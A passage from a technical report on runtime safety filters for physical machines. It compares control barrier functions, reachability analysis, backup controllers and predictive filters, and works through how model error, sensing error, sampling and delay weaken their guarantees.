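| Predictive safety filter | a model and a small terminal set | an action and a plan | a search in every cycle | full, if a valid plan exists at the start |
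| Neural barrier | a model and training data | a network that computes h | training, then verification | none until verified |

#### Derivation by hand

To check a proposed set by hand, an engineer finds the worst state on its edge and confirms that the actuators can keep the system inside the set from there. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) does this for a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 4.1 metres per second for each kilometre between them, and the thrusters push with at most 1 newton along each axis. In the worst case, the spacecraft flies straight at its target at the highest permitted speed while its orbital motion accelerates it further. If the thrusters can then slow it as fast as the limit falls, the constraint set is itself a safe set.

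The printed inequality mistakenly compares the thrust in newtons with an acceleration, leaving out the spacecraft's mass. With the mass included, the thrusters are about 3.4 times too weak for the speed that the distance rule permits at 10 kilometres. The set is still safe because a separate limit of 10 metres per second on each axis rules out such speeds.

A correctly derived safe set may also leave out many states that the actuators could keep safe. Wabersich and colleagues applied several kinds of filter to the same pendulum, a 2-kilogram mass on top of a 1-metre rod. It had to stay within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. The motor, limited to 3 newton-metres of torque, can hold the pendulum still only up to about 8.6 degrees from upright. Their hand-made barrier function defines an ellipse that covers about 19% of the constraint set.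 Under a linear approximation of the pendulum, the viability kernel covers about half of the constraint set, so the ellipse leaves out more than half of the safe states.

#### Sum-of-squares optimisation

If the equations are polynomials, a computer can do the algebra. Sum-of-squares optimisation uses the fact that a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x, and nobody has to test individual values. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever h is, a solver searches for two sums of squares, s₀ and s₁, such that

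p = s₀ + s₁h

For the approaching car under full braking, ḣ = 0, so with α(h) = h the barrier condition ḣ + h ≥ 0 reduces to h ≥ 0, which holds on the safe set. Choosing s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1 completes the proof.

The search for s₀ and s₁ is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve reliably at moderate sizes. If h is also unknown, the product s₁h makes the problem harder. A common approach is to fix one factor while improving the other, then swap. If the search fails, a valid h may still exist at a higher degree.

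Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that engineers must also choose the polynomial's terms carefully. Including every term soon requires a lot of computation, since a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 coefficients in 2 variables and up to 1,820 in 12. In an example from *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), a proof with degree-2 polynomials had 870 parameters and took 11 seconds. At degree 4 it needed 16,360 parameters, and the paper gives no run time.

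#### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the viability kernel directly. Let ℓ(x) be the margin by which a state meets the limits, which for the car is the distance −x₁. The value function is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best to keep it large:

V(x) = max over all allowed controls of [min over all t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t))]

The viability kernel is the set of states with V ≥ 0. For the approaching car, the best control is full braking and the margin is smallest where the car stops, so V = −x₁ − x₂²/2, which is half of h. When the car is 2 metres from the wall and moving at a speed of 3, ℓ is 2 but V is −2.5, because even with full braking the car would stop 2.5 metres past the wall.

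For most machines nobody knows the best control in advance, so a computer works backwards in time. It sets V equal to ℓ at every point of a grid and then repeats the update

V(x) ← min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(F(x, u))}

until the values stop changing. F(x, u) is again the state one cycle later. The update takes the smaller of the margin now and the best margin achievable from the next state on. The method can also include a disturbance, such as wind, that always acts in the worst way. Hsu and colleagues describe that version as a game between the controller and the disturbance.

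A switching monitor can accept an action if V is non-negative at the next state. Where V is smooth, it is also a valid CBF. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues computed V on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop. They required V ≥ 0.02 instead of V ≥ 0 to allow for numerical error.

The grid is also the method's main weakness. With 50 points per variable, six variables need about 16 billion points and twelve need more than 10²⁰. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) left an HJ-based method out of its quadrotor tests because it does not scale to the model's 12 variables.

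#### Backup CBFs

A backup CBF avoids the grid by using a simulated backup run, as a switching monitor does, but it corrects the action gradually instead of switching. Let x_τ be the state that the backup controller u_b would reach τ seconds from now. The filter also computes a sensitivity matrix D_τ, which describes how x_τ shifts if the present state shifts slightly. For each of several times τ along the run, the filter adds one inequality to its quadratic program:

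∇ℓ(x_τ) · D_τ g(x)(u − u_b(x)) ≥ −α(ℓ(x_τ))

The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin predicted for that moment changes if the machine applies u instead of the backup action. A similar inequality keeps the end of the run inside the backup set.

Take the car 1 metre from the wall at 1.2 metres per second. Under full braking, it would stop after 1.2 seconds with 0.28 metres to spare. For each unit by which u exceeds −1, this stopping point moves towards the wall at 1.2 metres per second. With α(ℓ) = ℓ, it may move at only 0.28 metres per second, so

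u ≤ −1 + 0.28/1.2 = −0.77

Earlier points in the run give looser bounds. The hand-derived barrier function gave the same answer in this state, but here the filter needed only a simulation.

The inequality also avoids requiring actions that the actuators can't produce. If u is the backup action, the left-hand side is zero, so the inequality holds whenever the predicted margin is non-negative. The backup action respects the actuator limits, so the program then has at least one solution that the machine can carry out.

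The backup controller determines how large the safe set is. Wabersich and colleagues cite a study in which a well-designed backup controller gave a safe set close to the viability kernel. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method in which the backup controller's settings can change during operation. This allowed a simulated quadrotor with strict actuator limits to descend further towards its goal while landing in a narrow space. Backup CBFs can also run fast enough for a racing drone. Wabersich and colleagues describe one that flew at 100 kilometres per hour while an on-board backup CBF filter kept the pilot's commands from taking it out of its permitted area.

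#### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a new backup plan in every cycle instead of simulating a fixed controller. It chooses N actions, u₀ to u_(N−1), and solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖

subject to four requirements: the planned states follow the model, they all meet the limits, the actions stay within the actuators' range, and the last state lies in a terminal set that the machine can stay in. The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter then plans again. If some valid plan begins with the proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged.

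The rest of the old plan stays valid after each cycle, as with a monitor's stored plans. The next search therefore always has a solution, and the machine can follow what remains of the old plan if the solver is late.

On the pendulum, a plan of 20 steps of 0.05 seconds gave a safe set slightly larger than the HJ set with its numerical margin. A two-step plan gave a much smaller set, and that filter changed the proposed actions more than any other in the comparison. The 20-step plan required several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other methods.

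Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter would do if it had access to all future proposals. The primary controller pushed the pendulum as hard as it could, switching direction every two seconds for six seconds. The ideal filter intervened for the first 1.8 seconds and then left every proposal unchanged. The practical filters had to keep correcting because they did not have access to the controller's future proposals.

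### Learning a barrier function from data

A neural network can be trained as a barrier function for systems that are too large for a grid. The network takes a state as input and outputs a value for h. Training penalises it when it rates an unsafe state as safe or when no allowed action meets the barrier condition.

Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, trained networks to approximate the HJ value function, V. They penalised each network for violating the equation that V must satisfy, but some useless functions also satisfy it, including any constant that lies below ℓ everywhere. They therefore also trained on example states with estimated values of V, found by searching sequences of extreme actions, such as full throttle and full braking. Extreme actions are sufficient for almost every state because the rate of change of V is linear in the action, so its highest value occurs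 at a corner of the permitted range. Each network outputs ℓ minus a non-negative number, so it can never classify a state that already breaks a limit as safe.

To test the networks, they started simulated runs from random states and chose the action that raised the learned value fastest. Five of their 15 systems show the range:

| System | State variables | Rated safe, but broke a limit | Rated unsafe, but stayed within the limits |
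|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.00% | 1.1% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.16% | 2.6% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 1.17% | 6.0% |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 1.00% | 2.3% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 1.07% | 10.1% |

For the quadrotor, about 1.1% of the states that the network rated safe led to a violation. Without the example states, the rate was 5.75%, and most training runs on the pendulum produced no safe set.

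A 1% error rate over random states can differ from the share of missions that fail, because a primary controller that keeps pushing towards a limit spends much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where a small error in h can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. *ConDR* (2026) explains that the filter admits unsafe states when the learned value is too high, whereas a value that is too low only makes the filter cautious.

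*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) shows how such errors affect a complete filter. Its learned barrier for a quadrotor met the barrier condition on at least 99.9% of the region tested away from hover. When the filter used only this barrier and the quadratic program, 5 of 576 runs still ended in a collision, with an overlap of at most 6.6 centimetres. Adding a check of each action, with braking as a last resort, prevented all five collisions. These safeguards acted in 2 to 13% of time steps, almost always because the program's answer failed the check rather than because the program had no solution.

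An unverified barrier can reduce collisions but cannot rule them out. If a backup policy is unverified, however, a monitor can still test each of its plans before the system relies on it.

#### Verifying the network

To show that a learned function is a valid CBF, a verifier must prove that every state where the network outputs h ≥ 0 lies in the constraint set and has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition. Random tests cannot prove this because they leave gaps between the tested states.

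One approach gives the conditions to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for a counterexample and can prove that none exists. This becomes slow as networks grow. Vertovec and colleagues replaced the exact conditions with simpler bounds:

1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. In each simplex, enclose the network's output, its slopes and the equations of motion between linear upper and lower bounds.
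3. If even the least favourable bounds satisfy the conditions, mark the simplex as verified. If even the most favourable bounds violate them, the network is not a valid CBF.
4. If neither is the case, split the simplex along its longest edge and test both halves.

The new method completely verified all six benchmark networks. The quickest took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the SMT solver dReal. On two other networks, dReal ran out of time, while the new method needed 25 and 145 seconds. The slowest took 2,147 seconds (about 36 minutes) and required three million regions. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The benchmarks are small standard systems, including a cart-pole, which usually has four state variables. Each additional variable tends to multiply the number of regions, so this method also slows down steeply in higher dimensions.

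SMT solvers can still be fast if the problem has a helpful structure. For a robot arm with a flexible link, *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* verified a small network with eight inputs in 5.35 seconds. Each query had at most five free variables.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for barrier networks built from ReLU units, which output zero or pass their input through. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear in each one, so the test only needs to check Nagumo's condition in the regions that the boundary h = 0 crosses. A failed check proves that the set is not forward invariant, whereas earlier methods could fail to verify a valid barrier because their bounds were too loose. The test applies to systems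 whose controller is already fixed.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. They look for whole regions where a learned safe set fails, retrain the network on states from those regions, and run an exact verifier only when they find no more such regions. They verify the set for one fixed backup controller and then use it in a switching monitor. Their small racing car broke no limits in a realistic simulator or on a real track. But the proof covers a neural network model of the car's motion under that backup controller, so it applies to the real car only as far as the model is accurate.

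*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains the barrier on entire sets of states instead of single points. Once training converges, the barrier is valid and needs no separate check. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it. A wrong proposal wastes time but does no harm, because the proof does not depend on the formula's source.

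Learning methods that skip verification can handle much larger systems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports learned value functions for benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. Like the 13-variable quadrotor barrier, these functions are approximations, with no proof that every state they classify as safe is actually safe.

### Monitor, intervention and fallback

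Hsu and colleagues showed that all these filters have the same three parts. The fallback is a strategy that keeps the machine safe, such as a backup controller. The monitor is a function Δ(x, u) that may be non-negative only if the state x breaks no limit and the fallback can keep the machine safe after the action u. The intervention replaces the proposed action when necessary. If the fallback's action passes the monitor, the filter's output must pass too.

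They prove that a machine stays safe, whatever the primary controller proposes, if it starts in a state where the fallback passes the monitor. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the one for switching monitors. The fallback must always be available, even if the machine never uses it.

| Filter | Monitor | Fallback | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJ switching filter | is V ≥ 0 at the next state? | the action that keeps V highest | switch |
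| CBF filter | are h ≥ 0 and the barrier condition met? | the action that raises h fastest | nearest acceptable action |
| Simulated backup | does the backup run stay within the limits and reach the backup set? | the backup controller | switch |
| Predictive safety filter | does a valid plan begin with this action? | the rest of the last plan | nearest acceptable action |

The CBF filter has an implicit fallback even if its designer never specified one. For the car, it is full braking, which raises h fastest or lowers it least. The high-order barrier failed because its implicit fallback required harder braking than the car can produce. An engineer can therefore check a barrier function by identifying the action it requires at the edge of the set and determining whether the actuators can produce it.

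Engineers can also mix some parts of these methods. For example, they can compute a safe set with HJ reachability and use a CBF filter to stay in it, which gives them a large safe set and smooth corrections.

### Four filters for one spacecraft

Dunlap and colleagues compared four such combinations on their docking problem. The safe set came either from the hand-derived formula or from simulated backup runs, and the filter either switched or solved a quadratic program. The primary controller flew aggressively towards the target from 9.85 kilometres away and ignored the speed limits. The computation times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter:

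| Safe set | Intervention | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | switching | 1.00 |
| Formula | optimisation | 3.25 |
| Simulated run | switching | 11.31 |
| Simulated run | optimisation | 13.33 |

Most of the extra time comes from the simulation. Optimisation took more than three times as long as switching when the safe set had a formula, but only 18% longer when both filters used simulated runs. With simulated runs, the switching filter chattered, while the optimising filter's behaviour looked the same as with a formula. An engineer who has to simulate anyway can therefore get smooth corrections with little extra computing time.

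The comparison favours the formula because the thrusters were strong enough to make the constraint set safe without changing it, so a formula was available. For more complex machines, there is often no such formula. The comparison may also understate the computing time that simulation needs. Each simulated run covered only 5 seconds, in which the thrusters can change the speed along an axis by about 0.4 metres per second. That is generally too short to reach one of the parking orbits in the backup set, and longer runs would take more time to compute.

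## What model error, sensing error and sampling do to the guarantee

Every method for finding a safe set uses a model of the machine, so the guarantee is conditional. The machine stays within its limits if the model predicts its motion correctly, the filter receives the true state, and each action takes effect on time. No real machine meets these conditions exactly, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the machine behaves significantly differently from the model.

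A better model helps, but Wabersich and colleagues count deriving and verifying accurate models among the most time-consuming tasks in designing a safety-critical controller. A more complicated model also sometimes predicts worse than the simple one it replaces. Engineers therefore usually bound each error and build a margin for it into the filter.

### Brakes that are 10% too weak

The barrier function h = −2x₁ − x₂² relies on full braking slowing the car by 1 metre per second every second. Suppose worn brakes manage only 0.9. The car is on the edge of its supposed safe set, 0.72 metres from the wall at a speed of 1.2, and the filter brakes fully. The car now needs 1.2²/(2 × 0.9) = 0.8 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at

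√(1.2² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.72) ≈ 0.38 metres per second

From anywhere on that edge, the impact speed is about 32% of the speed at which the car began to brake.

Redoing the calculation for the weaker brakes gives h = −1.8x₁ − x₂². The highest safe speed 8 metres from the wall drops from 4 to 3.79 metres per second, and stopping from any given speed takes 11% more distance.

With a gentle α, the error can go unnoticed. In the earlier example, where the car approaches the wall at 2 metres per second, the filter with α(h) = h never commands more than 74% of full braking, which the worn brakes can still deliver. With α(h) = 4h it commands over 99%, and a car with worn brakes hits the wall at about 0.4 metres per second.

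### Disturbances with a known bound

A robust barrier condition covers a whole range of errors at once. The model gets an extra input w for everything it leaves out, such as wind, slopes or worn brakes:

ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

Engineers specify a bounded set W that contains every value w may take. The action must then satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g₁ h(x)u + L_g₂ h(x)w ≥ −α(h(x)) for every w in W

This is an infinite number of inequalities, which a quadratic program cannot handle. But if W is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a box, the filter only needs to check its corners. The left-hand side is linear in w, so it takes its lowest value at a corner. A polytope with q corners therefore gives q inequalities, each still linear in u.

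For the car, let ẋ₂ = u + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1. Worn brakes at full force correspond to w = 0.1. With the redone barrier function, the two corners give

u ≤ α(h)/(2x₂) − 0.8 and u ≤ α(h)/(2x₂) − 1

The second is stricter, and full braking always satisfies it inside the safe set. If the filter keeps the old barrier function and only adds the disturbance to the inequality, it requires u ≤ −1.1 at the edge, which the brakes cannot deliver, so the safe set has to shrink too. Similarly, Garg and colleagues point out that a large enough margin for sampling requires inadmissible actions, and the function is then no longer a valid CBF for that machine.

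A fixed worst-case bound restricts the system more than necessary if the disturbance is usually small. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) instead estimates the disturbance during operation and reserves a margin only for the error of that estimate. If a car on a slope keeps accelerating by 0.05 more than commanded, the filter can correct for 0.05 instead of assuming the worst case of 0.1. The estimate needs time to settle, and the method assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. It also cannot detect a fault that has not yet had an effect, so it has no data on how well a car brakes at full force until the car has braked hard.

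#### Reachable sets for simulated backups

A monitor that simulates backup runs has a similar problem, because a single run covers only one possible disturbance. It therefore needs reachable sets. The reachable set at time t contains every state the machine could be in after t seconds under the backup controller, for any disturbance within the bounds. The monitor accepts a proposal if these sets stay within the limits and one of them lies entirely inside the backup set.

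Suppose the car's full braking force is between 0.9 and 1. After one second of braking from 1.2 metres per second, it has travelled 0.70 to 0.75 metres and is moving at 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second. It stops 0.72 to 0.80 metres from where it began braking, so the monitor has to keep 0.80 metres free.

Exact reachable sets usually take too long to compute in a control loop, so a technique called mixed monotonicity encloses them in boxes. It tracks a lower and an upper bound for every state variable in one simulation with twice as many variables. The boxes contain some states that the machine cannot reach, such as one where a car has covered only 0.70 metres but is still moving at 0.3 metres per second. On some machines, these extra states make the monitor reject safe actions.

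Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, used such boxes in a CBF filter for two 700-gram quadrotors. An unsafe controller directed both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them a safe distance apart. It ran 100 times a second, typically taking 2.5 to 3 milliseconds per computation. The calculation allowed for sideways disturbances of only 0.0000005 metres per second squared, about a twenty-millionth of gravity. Even a slight draught exceeds that, so the formal guarantee almost certainly did not cover the flight. The flight is still good evidence that the method is fast enough.

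### Bounding the violation

Input-to-state safety is a weaker guarantee than robust safety. It allows the machine to leave the safe set but limits how far, and that limit approaches zero as the disturbance shrinks to zero.

Take a slow robot that sets its speed directly and must not cross a line in front of a wall. Let h be its distance to the line, so the filter with α(h) = ah limits its approach speed to ah. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides towards the wall at up to w̄, then

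ḣ ≥ −ah − w̄

The right-hand side is zero at h = −w̄/a, so the robot never gets further than w̄/a past the line. With a slide of 5 centimetres per second, that distance is 5 centimetres for a = 1 and 1 centimetre for a = 5. The designer can draw the line w̄/a in front of the wall.

This works because the robot can back away as fast as it slides. The car on the edge of its safe set is already braking fully, so it cannot compensate in the same way.

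Designers can also strengthen the barrier condition. If an unknown disturbance d adds to the action, they require

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) + ‖L_g h(x)‖²/ε

The disturbance changes ḣ by L_g h(x)d. Completing the square shows that the new term offsets all but ε‖d‖²/4 of the worst case, so a small ε keeps the violation small. But a small ε also makes the filter needlessly conservative far from the edge of the safe set. The tunable version lets ε grow with h, so the new term matters mainly near the edge.

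*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) applied this method to an automated truck following another vehicle. The disturbance represented air drag, rolling resistance, engine behaviour and delays. In a detailed simulation, a filter designed without accounting for the disturbance avoided a crash but let h become negative, so the truck came closer than the required distance. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) tested the method on a real truck. The truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded one, and the experimenters redesigned the controller using that difference as the disturbance.

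### Safe with what probability?

Some disturbances have no known maximum. If gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of any size is possible, and given unlimited time one will come that the actuators cannot counter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety over a limited period, requiring the machine to avoid failure for T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

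The acceptable chance of failure per step depends on how long the system has to stay safe. A controller that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If the steps are independent, the chance of failure per step has to be below about 1 in 3.6 million for a 99% chance of an hour without failure.

Eisele and colleagues learn the model of the motion from data, which adds uncertainty about the model. They train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an unreliable prediction. Their filter steers away from regions where the networks disagree, as well as from failures. As more data come in, the reliable region grows and the filter becomes less restrictive. On a cart-pole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training at least 100-fold compared with established methods. The guarantee holds on the real machine only if the model is accurate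 wherever the networks agree.

### When the learned model is wrong

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) shows how much a filter depends on the accuracy of its model. The same kind of filter worked on some simulated machines and failed on others, and the size of the model error predicted where it would fail.

A Koopman model describes a complicated motion with linear equations by adding more variables. It turns the state into a longer list z that contains the original variables and, in this study, 32 nonlinear functions of them. It then predicts the next list as Az + Bu. Kushwaha and Biron fitted A and B to 10,000 recorded steps of random behaviour. They measured how far the predicted h was off on 2,000 further steps and used the 95th percentile of this error as a margin ρ. The filter requires

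h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ

With η = 0.9, h may fall by up to 90% in one step, and the margin covers the prediction error. If the actual error never exceeds ρ and some allowed action always meets the condition, h stays non-negative.

They trained policies with and without this filter, using the same learning algorithm. The cart of the cart-pole had to stay within 20 centimetres of the centre, the quadrotor above a minimum height, and the two running robots below a speed limit:

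| Task | Margin ρ | Steps in violation without filter | Steps in violation with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.70 | 78% | 37% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, horizontal body) | 1.78 | 98% | 83% |

The filter prevented every violation on the cart-pole without reducing reward, but it was practically inactive on the running robots. The lowest value of h in an episode averaged about −7.8 for the walker and −18.8 for the HalfCheetah, so both went far beyond the speed limit. The linear model could not predict the abrupt change in a robot's speed when a foot hits the ground.

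The program nevertheless returned an action at every step. Like many practical filters, it contains a slack variable ξ, which lets it fall short of the condition at a price:

h(Az + Bu) + ξ ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ

Slack prevents the software from crashing when no action meets the condition. But with enough slack, every action satisfies the relaxed inequality, so satisfying it no longer implies safety. At h = −7.8, for example, the walker's filter requires the next h to be at least 0.1 × (−7.8) + 0.70 = −0.08. No robot can lose that much speed in one step, so slack had to make up nearly all of the difference. Kushwaha and Biron report that the filters on both robots often used slack.

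They also argue that when h is far below zero, any action meets the condition. Their formula does not support this, since it requires h to return almost to zero in a single step, and slack is the better explanation.

A stricter condition did not help. With η = 0.7, the filter overrode the walker's policy in 85% of steps, and the robot hardly learned to walk. With η = 0.5, the condition was impossible to meet at most steps, so the filter relaxed it with slack, and the walker broke the limit 84.5% of the time. These were single training runs, but the problem was already visible in the margin ρ, which was hundreds of times larger for the running robots than for the cart-pole. Engineers can calculate ρ before training. They should also log slack separately from violations.

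Even a well-chosen ρ does not give a guarantee for a whole episode. Conformal prediction sorts the measured errors and picks one near the top as the margin. If the next error comes from the same distribution, the margin covers it with a chosen probability. For two barriers and 1,000 steps, a total failure probability of 2% leaves 1 in 100,000 for each barrier at each step. That requires about 100,000 measured errors. With 2,000, the method returns an infinite margin, which no action can meet. The errors must also come from the kind of motion the trained policy produces, but Kushwaha and Biron measured them on random motion.

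### When the filter has only an estimate of the state

A filter receives a state estimate x̂ that software computes from sensor readings. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* states that the barrier condition must still hold for the true state, which is unknown.

If the error has a known bound, the filter can choose an action that is acceptable for every state within that bound of the estimate. Suppose the car's sensors put it 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1 metre per second, with errors of up to 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second. In the worst case, the car is 1.9 metres away and moving at 1.1 metres per second. With α(h) = h, the highest permitted acceleration falls from 0.5 to 0.18 metres per second squared.

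*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) turned this idea into a general condition:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − (c₀ + c₁‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

c₀ and c₁ grow with the possible error. c₁ multiplies the size of the action because an error in L_g h has a larger effect when the action is large. The condition is no longer linear in u, but computers can still solve the resulting problem efficiently.

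This condition can also require more braking than is available. At an estimated 0.72 metres from the wall and a speed of 1.2, the worst case is already outside the safe set, and the filter with α(h) = h requires 117% of full braking. The filter therefore has to keep the estimate away from such states.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for estimation error in simulated backup runs. The filter starts the run from the estimated state and, at each moment of the run, subtracts a margin for the error from the value of the safety function. If the result is never negative, the true state is safe as well. The paper also proves that an allowed action always exists, even with limited actuators.

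*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines backup sets with measurement-robust barriers. The combination was more robust than a standard CBF filter in tests on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) takes an approach closer to input-to-state safety. It guarantees that the system stays in the original safe set when estimation errors are small, but only in a somewhat larger set when the errors are larger.

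All these methods need a bound on the error. Al-Eryani (2026) argues in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that a monitor needs separate conditions if an attacker can corrupt its measurements, because deliberate errors do not follow any known error rate.

### Between two checks

A digital controller holds each action until the next check, so an action can meet the barrier condition at one check and violate it before the next. For example, suppose the car with its original brakes is 0.55 metres from the wall, moving at 1 metre per second, and the filter uses a steep α(h) = 20h. At this point h is 0.1, and the filter allows the car to coast. A tenth of a second later, h is −0.1, and even with full braking the car hits the wall at about 0.3 metres per second.

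The discrete-time barrier condition looks at the next check instead of the present rate of change:

h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_k), with η above 0 and at most 1

If h is non-negative now, it will be non-negative at every later check. The parameter η replaces α. With η = 0.1, h may lose up to a tenth of its value per cycle, and with η = 1 it may drop to zero. In the example, the car must brake at about half strength even with η = 1.

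This condition has two drawbacks. The next value of h usually depends nonlinearly on u, so the filter is no longer a simple quadratic program. Koopman filters avoid this because their model and barrier are both linear. The condition also does not guarantee safety between checks. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres between checks a tenth of a second apart, so it could hit a thin post even though it is clear of the post at both checks.

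#### A margin for the whole interval

A sampled-data barrier keeps the continuous condition but adds a margin ν that covers the whole interval of length T:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) + ν(T)

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) starts from a standard margin,

ν(T) = (l₁Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1)

where Δ is the highest speed at which the state can change, l₂ limits how strongly the motion depends on the state, and l₁ does the same for the terms of the barrier condition. For short intervals, ν is roughly l₁ΔT, so checking twice as often halves it.

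The margin requires stronger actions and stops the machine from using a band of states along the edge. With α(h) = ah, the band reaches up to h = ν/a. A steeper α narrows this band, but only to a point, because l₁ also grows with a.

The standard margin is sized for the worst state and applied everywhere. A local margin depends on the current state and can be much smaller. For the car, it can shrink as the car slows, like the switching monitor's threshold. A fixed margin that covers one cycle of full throttle at 4 metres per second is 1.62, which would keep even a parked car 81 centimetres from the wall.

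Checking more often helps less when most of the error comes from another source. In a numerical example from *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023), increasing the sampling interval tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, increased the margin by only 9%, apparently because most of the margin covered the disturbance.

Designers can also accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that for any slightly enlarged safe set, a small enough sampling error keeps the system inside it, provided h is a reasonable measure of the distance from the edge.

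#### Delay

Delays add to the stopping distance. A car that normally needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second needs 2.4 metres if it coasts for 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond. The filter can allow for this because it has a record of the commands sent but not yet carried out. It predicts the state in which the new action will take effect and applies the barrier condition to that state. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) covers held and delayed actions for backup CBFs. Its simulated backup controller holds each action until the next update, as the real computer does.

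#### A test on hardware

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested a switching monitor that covers both disturbances and held commands. They used a model spacecraft that floats on air bearings and turns with gas thrusters. A person with a joystick tried to point its laser into a ring about 5.5 metres away, while the monitor had to keep the laser outside. The limit on the measured angle was 175 degrees.

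The controller updated ten times a second. At each update, the monitor treated the person's current command as held for 0.6 seconds, or six update intervals. It then computed where the backup controller could take the spacecraft over the next 15 seconds, with disturbance torques of up to 0.02 newton-metres. The computation used 156 boxes and ran in about 1 millisecond.

The angle never exceeded 175 degrees in the recorded run of about a minute. The monitor took over several times, then returned control. One run by one operator cannot establish a failure rate. But unlike the quadrotor flight, this test used a plausible disturbance bound of up to 4% of the torque available on the weaker axes.

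### What the margins cost

For the car, one can calculate how many states each margin removes. The last column gives the share of the safe approach states within 8 metres of the wall that is left:

| Allowance | Highest speed at 8 m | Highest speed at 0.5 m | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Brakes 10% weaker | 3.79 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Estimate off by up to 10 cm and 0.1 m/s | 3.87 | 0.79 | 94% |
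| Brakes respond 0.2 s late | 3.80 | 0.82 | 93% |
| Weak brakes, estimation error and delay together | 3.50 | 0.59 | 83% |
| One cycle of full throttle, local margin | 3.80 | 0.81 | 93% |
| One cycle of full throttle, fixed margin | 3.79 | not allowed | 85% |

Far from the wall, the car loses hardly any speed. Close to it, the first three allowances together reduce the permitted speed by 41%, which matters for a machine that has to work near its limits, such as a parking car. The fixed sampling margin removes about twice as many states as the local one for the same protection.

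The combined allowance covers the case where the brakes, the sensors and the timing are all at their worst at once. That may be rare, but a smaller allowance would need evidence that the errors do not occur together. The bounds also have to be right. If the brakes are 20% weaker instead of 10%, a car on the edge of the safe set calculated for 10% hits the wall at a third of its speed when it began to brake.

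## Training a learned controller with the filter in place

So far, this report has treated the primary controller as fixed. If the controller is a policy that is still learning, engineers must also decide whether to use the filter during training. They can add the filter only after training, use it both during and after training, or use it only during training.

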